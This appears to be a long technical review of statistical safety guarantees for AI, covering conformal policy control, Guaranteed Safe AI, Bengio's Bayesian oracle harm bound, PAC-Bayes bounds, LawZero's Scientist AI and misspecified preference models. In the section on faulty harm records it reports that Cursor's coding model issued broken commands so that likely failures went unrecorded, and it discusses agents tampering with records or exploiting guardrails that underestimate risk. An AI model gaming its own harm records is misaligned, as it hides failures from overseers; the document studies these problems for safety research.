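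### Guarantees that allow for selection

Conformal methods face the same difficulty. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain that choosing the most heavily optimized policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. A prediction set that is valid for any policy fixed in advance may lose its coverage guarantee once the developer uses it to choose the policy.

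The method starts from a policy that the developer already knows to be safe. It sets a limit, β, on how many times more likely any response can become under the new policy. A small β keeps the new policy close to the safe one, and a large β allows nearly all of the optimized behaviour.

1. Collect responses from the safe policy and record which ones cause harm. To estimate the risk of a new policy, weight each response by how much more likely it is under that policy.
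2. Start with a small β and raise it only while the estimated risk, with an added allowance for the next response, stays below the chosen limit.
3. Draw responses from the safe or the optimized policy and reject some of them at random, so that the accepted ones follow the policy for that β.

The calculation accounts for how the data determine β, so choosing β this way does not invalidate the result. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy, known response probabilities, losses with a fixed maximum and an environment that stays the same, but it does not require a correct reward model.

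It also limits only the expected risk. A procedure has an expected risk of 1% if it produces a harmless policy nine times out of ten and a policy with a 10% harm rate the tenth time. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for the stronger guarantee that the deployed policy's risk exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. They prove this only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, so the theorem does not bound the failure probability after any particular number of updates. The bound also applies to each round separately, so with δ at 5%, a hundred rounds could include five unsafe policies on average.

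### What a guarantee must specify

These differences matter because two guarantees with the same percentage can promise very different things. A usable guarantee needs at least five parts.

- **The harm.** "Unsafe" has to become something that people can check, such as advice to exceed the maximum dose of a drug.
- **The population of inputs.** A bound for ordinary users' prompts does not cover attackers' prompts. The population may also react to the system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles, which would undermine a safety record from earlier test drives.
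- **The failure probability.** Most statistical guarantees need two numbers, the harm rate they allow and the chance that the bound itself is wrong.
- **The period covered.** If a model of the world is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a proof based on it holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, that is 37% after a million steps.
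- **The assumptions.** These might include accurate labels, independent samples and a policy that nobody has updated since the test.

A measured calibration error, such as those in *RewardUQ*, provides very little of what a safety guarantee needs. It covers only predicted preferences on a particular set of comparisons, and it doesn't define a harm or a period of use.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a general structure with three components for producing such guarantees. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

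One proposed use is DNA synthesis. The specification would require a machine to refuse any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or another substance harmful to health. Whether a sequence is harmful depends on what it does in a body, so a world model is needed to describe how molecular structures cause disease. The verifier would then check that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a limit.

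The world model can include two kinds of uncertainty. When the uncertainty has probabilities, a posterior over possible models represents it. When nobody can justify probabilities, as with much human behaviour, the world model can list a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to check every one.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to verified abstractions of the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee to short proofs that people can check themselves. Ordinary RLHF would rank low on these scales because it has no explicit world model and leaves annotators to judge what counts as safe.

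They also doubt that learned rewards are ready to serve as specifications. Even an unlimited amount of most kinds of data cannot identify a single reward function, and people usually cannot interpret the function that training produces. It should also be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing. RLHF, however, keeps pushing the policy towards higher rewards, limited mainly by the KL penalty.

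### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only bugs in the program. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect verification would leave the other 80% or so. Chatbots are even harder to verify, because to prove that an answer will not misinform anyone, developers would need to model where it will end up and who will read it.

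Hatfield-Dodds makes two further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for current verification tools. And using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality.

The objection about size has limited force against this framework, which can check a system's outputs without verifying its weights. The objection about the world model is more serious. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, it can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. Such a cautious test would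 also reject some useful gene therapies.

The same reply defends proofs that cover only short periods. A monitor can compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The main controller then only needs a proof that the backup could still recover over the next few steps. The reply adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

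These arguments are most convincing for systems such as power grids, where the science is well understood and a safe fallback may exist. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is not promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for safety to be defined formally. Developers of language models may still be able to verify narrower properties, such as which commands a model can run.

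The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, but the programme has changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so paying a team to develop specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) says that countries are now less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", and that the programme's applications now focus first on cybersecurity.

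Better AI provers make the verifier easier to build, but they do not establish that a specification captures the harm people care about. Ammann expects human auditing to concentrate on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. For systems that learn from data, one of those assumptions concerns the prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a posterior over theories as the world model, and its bounds on harm require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

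## What safety bounds can be proved from a posterior?

A posterior can give a bound on the probability of harm that holds at every step of learning, even when the kind of data changes and the developer keeps updating the system. Bengio and colleagues proved such a bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. The proof is short, but it assumes the true theory is among the candidates, and with a realistic number of candidates the bound can be so conservative that enforcing it blocks nearly every action. Other theorems avoid some of these problems, but they bound different quantities, such as average reward.

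### The most cautious plausible theory

In this setting, a theory is a complete account of how observations arise, including the probability of harm after each possible action. For a model trained on human feedback, a theory would combine a reward function, a description of how annotators choose, and a hypothesis about which responses cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of experts. Every member's theory fits the data equally well and one member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide a danger that only a minority foresees, and the right member may be in that minority. The highest forecast of danger is at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit on the danger.

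In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method ranks them by posterior probability and admits only some. It admits a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose we use four theories to assess a command that a model has proposed.

| Theory | Posterior | Forecast of harm | Posterior as a fraction of the running total |
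|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| C | 0.06 | 8% | 0.06 |
| D | 0.04 | 50% | 0.04 |

With α = 0.05, the plausible set contains A, B and C, and its highest forecast is 8%. The average over the whole posterior is only 2.6%, which would be a serious underestimate if C were true. If D is true, the 8% bound is wrong too, and α must be 0.04 or lower for the set to include D. The theorem gives a value of α that keeps the true theory in the set. A guardrail can then block any action for which the highest forecast in the set exceeds a chosen limit.

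### Why the truth stays plausible

Let p be the current posterior probability of the true theory, and let W = 1/p. After a new observation z, Bayes' rule gives

new W = W · M(z) / P*(z)

Here P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory, and M(z) is the average of the probabilities that all the theories give to z, weighted by their posteriors. Since the true theory generates the data, the expected value of the new W is

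Σ P*(z) · W · M(z) / P*(z) = W · Σ M(z) ≤ W

The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory, so the values of M(z) add up to at most one. W is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value.

The two annotator hypotheses illustrate this. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true, so the annotator picks the candid answer 80% of the time. Its prior is 0.5, so W starts at 2. A candid choice raises its posterior to 0.67 and lowers W to 1.5. A flattering choice lowers its posterior to 0.25 and raises W to 4. The expected value of W after one choice is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, which is its starting value.

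A non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value (Ville's inequality, 1939). Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that never makes money on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying the stock and selling when it did.

A twentyfold rise in W means a twentyfold fall in the posterior of the true theory. So with probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never falls below δ times its prior. In the annotator example with δ = 0.05, it stays at or above 0.025 with probability at least 95%. Four flattering choices in a row at the start would push it to 0.012, but an annotator of this type starts that way only 0.16% of the time.

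The bound on harm follows immediately. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the plausible set, because the running total is never more than one. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest forecast in the plausible set

In general, nobody can improve on the factor δ. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a 5% chance, a rival theory predicts it with certainty, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory's prior is small, the true theory's posterior falls by a factor of nearly 20, and later data cannot raise it again.

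### Why updating and search do not break the bound

This bound is time-uniform, meaning that with probability 1 − δ it holds at all steps simultaneously. A developer can check the system after every update, or stop whenever the results look best, without weakening the bound.

The bound does not require the observations to be independent samples from a fixed source, because each theory predicts the next observation from all earlier ones and can therefore describe data that shift over time. In RLHF, the latest policy determines which responses annotators compare next. If that choice depends only on earlier data and chance, it has the same probability under every theory and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the bound still holds when the policy is retrained after every batch. If people's preferences drift, the true theory has to describe the drift.

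The bound also covers every possible action at once, so it still holds when a system searches over many responses. The calibrated filter in the previous section failed when a system drew 10,000 responses and delivered the one with the highest reward. With this bound, every response that passes the guardrail, including the one the search selects, has a true probability of harm of at most C. For this to hold, the theories must account for everything the search uses, including the reward.

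When the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the guardrail can use a simpler check based on the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. That prediction is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not establish how much data this takes.

Neither version limits the total risk over many actions. If each of 25 independent actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 93%. To keep the total chance of harm over a million actions to at most 1% plus δ, C would have to be about one in 100 million.

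### What the guarantee costs

The bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. It also requires α to be below δ times that prior. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. At the start, every theory is in the plausible set, so the guardrail allows only actions that are safe enough under all 1,024 theories.

Data can shrink the set of theories, at a rate that depends on how much their predictions differ. A wrong theory drops out once it is about 20,000 times less probable than the theories ranked above it. If an annotator actually chooses candour 80% of the time and the wrong theory predicts 40%, this takes about 30 comparisons on average. If the true rate is 50% and the wrong theory predicts 51%, it takes about 50,000.

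The numbers become far more extreme for open-ended theories about the world. A common prior gives a theory that takes n bits to write down a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Even a theory of only 125 characters of plain text takes 1,000 bits, so its prior is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The resulting set includes almost any theory that fits the past. For example, adding a 50-character clause to the true theory, predicting that the next new kind of command will cause a disaster, lowers its probability by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, which is far too little to exclude it. Past data cannot exclude the altered theory either, because it agrees with the true one about everything so far. The guardrail would therefore block every new kind of command.

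Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would count against theories that predict harm from it and so help with actions the mentor has tried. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people can imagine what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world.

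A developer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing that theory's prior probability. If α is set too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and the developer may not be able to detect the mistake from the data.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an independent critique, raises the same problem for realizability that Hatfield-Dodds raised for world models. Checking realizability for a system with open-ended uses would require most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The critique adds that the proofs cover only countable sets of theories. Reward models stored on a computer meet that condition because there are finitely many of them. But a last layer with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible settings, so a uniform prior over them would require an impractically small α.

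The proof uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large reward model. Approximating the plausible set is even harder, because before every action the guardrail has to search the set for the theory under which that action is most likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and do this search quickly. The bound would then depend on how accurate those networks are, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk they underestimate. The proof covers every action only when the forecasts are exact, so letting the agent search for actions would be dangerous again.

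### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent chooses among ten actions, called arms, for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. The reward is the number of features on a hidden list that the chosen arm has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 1,024 possible lists are the theories.

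If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average payoff, so pulling that arm causes an explosion about half the time. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

The experiment compared the cautious guardrail with one that uses the average forecast over the posterior and one that knows the true theory, over 10,000 episodes each. The cautious guardrail's behaviour depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, even when the limit C was relatively high, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

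Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those of the average forecast, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The theorem guarantees little at these values, because its lower bound on the probability that the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk is 1 − 1,024α, which is below zero once α exceeds about 0.001. In practice, the estimate was high enough much more often than the bound guarantees. But with a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk where underestimates are most dangerous, on arms that really had a 50% chance of exploding.

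The conditions were also ideal, because the true theory was always among the theories the agent considered and the agent could calculate its posterior exactly. Even so, the guardrail was useful mainly at settings where the proof did not apply.

### When the record of harm is wrong

The posterior is computed from records of harm, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what the harm signal means. Under the first, the signal appears when harm has occurred, and under the second, it appears when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so data never change the ratio of their probabilities. If the recording fails, the ratio shifts towards the second theory, because the data come from the records.

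An agent that follows the second theory could avoid "harm" by interfering with the records. Cursor's coding model did something similar when it learned to issue broken commands, which kept likely failures from being recorded.

The plausible set offers some protection. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But an accidental failure may end this protection, because the data then start to count against the theory that describes real harm.

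Another problem with RLHF is that comparisons record which answer an annotator prefers, not whether either answer would harm somebody. Two theories that share a reward function but differ on what causes harm would predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how to design a process that generates evidence about harm and how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into something that has a probability.

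### Regret bounds

Most theorems about learning from rewards bound regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy. In posterior sampling, a well-studied method, the learner draws a reward function from the posterior, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. Its regret typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

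A small average shortfall can still allow serious harm. If the total shortfall after a million responses is 1,000, the average is only 0.001. But with rewards between 0 and 1, those million responses could include 1,000 that are as bad as possible. The bounds proved by Wu and colleagues and by Kang for learners with a single estimate are tighter, but they also limit only the total shortfall in reward, not the shortfall of any single response.

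Posterior sampling also learns by trying uncertain actions, some of which may be harmful. Bengio and colleagues therefore contrast Osband and Van Roy's 2017 analysis of posterior sampling with their own work, which proposes a guardrail meant to provide safety without depending on dangerous exploration.

Pessimistic methods do not need to explore. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the true reward r(y) of every response is within u(y) of the estimate r̂(y). The developer chooses the response ŷ with the highest value of r̂(y) − u(y). If y* is the best response, then

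r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − u(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2u(y*)

The first and last steps use the error limits, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest cautious score. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best response, however uncertain the other responses are. This is a good reason to use pessimism when the data cover good responses well. But if the reward leaves out some kind of harm, the response it ranks best may be harmful even though the theorem holds. To prove that the error limits are valid, theorists usually assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula and, as before, that the true reward belongs to a known family (realizability).

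### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do without realizability. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The developer chooses a prior P over predictors before seeing the data, and afterwards may choose any distribution Q over them. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the n examples are independent samples from one population, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

true loss ≤ loss on the sample + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

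Both losses are averages over predictors drawn from Q. The bound holds even if the prior does not contain the truth, though a bad prior makes it loose. Q can be an approximate posterior, such as a Laplace approximation or an ensemble, because the formula includes a penalty for Q's distance from the prior and uses Q's own losses.

With 10,000 examples, a KL divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05, the true loss is at most 5.4 percentage points above the loss on the sample. If the loss on the sample is zero, a sharper version of the bound puts the true loss below 0.6%. For a harm classifier, that could be a useful guarantee about ordinary responses.

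The bound's weakness is that it holds only for a fixed population. Policy training changes the responses, so the bound does not directly apply to the new ones. If the new policy makes every response at most k times as likely as before, its loss is at most k times the old limit. With k = 100, a limit of 0.6% becomes 60%, and reinforcement learning can change the probabilities of responses by far more than a factor of 100. A developer could collect a new sample after each update, but each new bound would cover only the population that produced its sample.

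The oracle bound holds even if the data distribution changes, provided the true theory is among the candidates. A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require a true candidate, but it assumes that the data distribution stays the same. Continual RLHF may well violate both assumptions.

### LawZero's case for a disinterested predictor

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, proposes to do without learned rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF rewards answers for their effects on the people who judge them, which encourages a model to steer people. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. Separate code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

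The training data are separated into facts and claims. A measurement or a proof counts as a fact, but most text becomes a record that a particular source made a claim. The Predictor treats the truth of the claim as unknown and estimates its probability. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write without imitating their goals.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The paper illustrates this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so an ordinary accuracy test would not stop the Predictor from steering the number towards any value. Invariance requires the forecasts to be mirror images on either side of zero. This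 rules out a Predictor that pushes the number towards 5 from both sides, but still allows one that pushes it towards zero.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Dangerous means that using the Predictor, with its guardrail, raises the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The proof sorts Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization, and let E be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. Then at each training step,

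P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ E · R

Within any band, the dangerous fraction is at most R before training and grows by at most a factor of E, so it is at most E · R afterward. An average over bands is therefore also at most E · R. If R were one in a billion and E were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The algebra is sound, so the safety case depends on whether E and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly. Experiments could disprove that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a band, but they could not prove it on their own. Sampling random networks would not help much, because almost none predict well enough to fall in the bands that trained Predictors reach.

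The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had that misconception, the fraction making all the errors would be 1%. The experiments with ensembles showed that reward models do share errors of this kind.

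Training could also favour such a misconception without rewarding harm, if the misconception happened to go along with a good fit to the data. The paper allows for such accidental links in E and argues that they should be weak, but it does not show this for any particular system.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem measures harm according to the exact posterior, not the world. If the posterior misses a hazard, a Predictor can cause that harm without counting as dangerous. One assumption connecting the posterior to reality is realizability, which means that at least one of the theories under consideration is correct. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model, so it is plausible that a correct theory is included, though possibly with a minute prior. The safety case also assumes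 that the exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Developers would have to check this for each use, because the acceptable risks of many individual answers could add up to an unacceptable one.

LawZero (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, attacks through malicious queries, or interactions between several Predictors. The paper leaves people to decide what counts as harm, and it gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method.

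Critics of earlier versions of the proposal focused on how people would use such a system. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* notes that no theorem about training can prevent somebody from building an agent around the Predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that good science requires actively seeking information, and that a truthful answer about how to cure cancer might be to build an agent. The 2026 paper responds to the objection about seeking information by assigning that task to separate code with explicit, audited rules. This keeps goals out of the Predictor's training, but the safety of the combined system still has to be shown. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would still use an untrusted AI if its guardrail has to be equally intelligent.

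For continual learning, the most important restriction is that each training run uses a fixed dataset. Developers may add the effects of released answers to the data for a later run, but they may not use those effects to reward the current Predictor or to choose between saved versions of it. Cursor's practice of turning users' reactions into rewards every few hours would break this rule. A developer could still use a Predictor to check the responses of a policy trained with RLHF. The theorem would then apply to the Predictor but not to the policy, which would keep learning from rewards.

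## What if the model of human preferences is wrong?

If no hypothesis in the prior describes how people choose, more data still narrows the posterior, but around a wrong answer. Statisticians call this misspecification. It violates realizability, the assumption behind the oracle bound, and can happen even if people's preferences never change. A misspecified reward model can assign high probability to a wrong account of what people want, and a machine that acts on it may have no reason to let people correct it.

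### Growing confidence in a wrong hypothesis

Suppose annotators choose the candid answer over the flattering one 60% of the time, but the model includes only the two earlier hypotheses, which predict candid choices 80% and 40% of the time. After 600 candid choices in 1,000 comparisons, hypothesis 2 is about 17 billion times as probable as hypothesis 1. Nearly all the posterior probability is on the hypothesis that annotators usually prefer flattery, although they usually chose the candid answer.

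This happens because Bayes' rule favours the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true choice probabilities. The divergence is 0.105 for hypothesis 1 and 0.081 for hypothesis 2. On average, each comparison adds the difference, about 0.0236, to the log odds in favour of hypothesis 2, or about 23.6 over 1,000 comparisons.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. The posterior concentrates near the closest hypothesis if the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near it and the set of hypotheses is not too complex. They also showed that a wrong model can be harmless. For instance, a regression that wrongly assumes Gaussian errors can still find the right curve.

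Confidence can grow faster when the prior excludes the truth. Normally the width of a posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved that the width can shrink in proportion to 1/n in some directions if the prior excludes the truth and the closest hypothesis it permits lies at its edge. Suppose a developer's prior rules out any score difference below 1 in favour of candour, but the true preference rate is 60%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.41. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior concentrates just above 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.0008. A prior that allowed every difference would give a posterior centred near 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

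### How disagreement disappears

Even when the prior allows every score difference, a mistake in the preference model can go unnoticed. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a blunt medical prognosis because they want the facts, and 40% always prefer a gentle one because they want reassurance. A Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function converges to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation of that difference is 1/√(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.02.

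That accurately summarizes how often a randomly chosen annotator picks A. But the model would reach the same result if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time. Either response would then suit everybody, whereas here each response fails a large group. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that disagreement among annotators only shrinks the margin between two scores and does not show up as uncertainty.

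Pessimism cannot help because it penalizes uncertainty, and there is almost none here. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule lowers the score difference by 0.002, and the best policy writes A about 58 times as often as B.

Even the standard deviation may be too small. If 100 annotators made 100 comparisons each, the developer has sampled only 100 people's opinions. The uncertainty about the wider population is then about 0.20, ten times the model's estimate.

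### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

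The Borda count can overturn a majority. If the medical example had a third response, C, and the 60% ranked the responses A, B, C while the 40% ranked them B, C, A, then B would win even though the majority prefers A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Bradley-Terry model now scores B about 0.3 above A, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. The order changed only because the developer added C, a response that nobody ranks first. This scoring method also rewards dishonesty, since the 60% could put A back on top by claiming to prefer C to B.

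Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot leaves out the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 units if the chatbot mentions it. Mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units on average, but the reward model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 lower. No method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because they record only which answer each person prefers.

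If hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response's value, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary carelessness is therefore much less of a problem than differences that favour particular responses.

### Misled and irrational annotators

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. Suppose they do not look up citations, and 70% prefer an answer with an invented citation to an honest answer without one. The posterior settles on a score advantage of 0.85 for the invented citation, and more such comparisons only narrow the posterior around that figure. Recording each annotator's identity would not help, because none of them know the citation is invented. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as labels from someone who checks the sources.

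A better likelihood could in principle allow for annotators' mistakes, but to identify those mistakes a developer needs assumptions or evidence beyond the annotators' choices. An annotator who reliably picks flattery may want flattery, or may want candour and be easily charmed, and the choices are the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring the simplest joint explanation is not enough to learn both a person's reward function and how their behaviour departs from it.

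### How large can the errors become?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that there is often no guarantee that a slightly wrong model of behaviour will lead to only slightly wrong rewards. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite.

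In any model where behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce a distance of nearly 1. For example, under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.02 gives a 50.5% chance of choosing A over B, and −0.02 gives 49.5%, so misjudging the choice rate by one percentage point can reverse the ranking. The distance ignores the size of rewards, so reversing a near-tie counts as much as reversing a strong preference, and the result may be less serious in practice than it looks.

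A slightly wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, can also be disastrous. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 1,000 now and a penalty of 1,010.10 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99 the two cancel, so the pair has no effect on behaviour and an observer cannot detect it. At 0.98 the pair is worth about 10, which could outweigh real rewards of around 1. Errors about how actions change the environment cause similar problems.

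By contrast, misjudging how consistently a person picks the better option does not change the inferred ranking, because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor. In RLHF, scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, so a developer can correct for the error by adjusting β.

These theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning, where a person acts over many steps. Comparing two complete responses involves no discounting or model of the environment, so only the result about near-ties carries over directly. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the set still contains the true one.

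### What richer models can repair

The simplest improvement is to keep track of who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) observes that a pooled reward model fits an average annotator who may match no real one, and calls partial pooling the classical remedy. Partial pooling estimates each annotator's preferences separately, then pulls the estimates towards the group average, most strongly for annotators with few labels. In the medical example, it would reveal two groups. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, or whether the system should ask users which kind of answer they want.

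Some richer likelihoods would still miss the groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets annotators differ in how consistently they follow a shared reward function. That helps with careless annotators, but if the shared function favours A, every annotator in the model leans towards A. Fitting is also harder, because learning rewards and consistency together is a nonconvex problem and an algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution.

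When nobody has recorded the context, a model can at least learn how much scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it does not shrink as data accumulate. They used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a "jailbroken" response to a safe one. A jailbroken response is a harmful one that a trick prompt got a chatbot to produce.

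| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution roughly halved the failures of the single-score model but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The test covered only fixed pairs of responses, so it does not show how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

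Comparisons also give limited information about the spread of scores. If scores are Gaussian, a 60% preference fits equally well with a mean difference of 0.25 and a combined standard deviation of 1, or a mean difference of 2.5 and a combined standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that preferences alone cannot identify such models and proposes adding two "anchors" to determine the mean and variance.

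### Safe Bayesian updating

Another approach keeps the wrong model but learns from the data more slowly. The developer raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. A cold posterior instead gives the data more weight than ordinary updating does.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that the conditions for settling on the hypothesis closest to the truth can fail in a simple problem. Half of their data points lay exactly on a flat line and the other half were scattered around it, but the model assumed the same scatter everywhere. The flat line was the closest hypothesis, but as data accumulated, the ordinary posterior moved towards more and more complicated curves that predicted badly.

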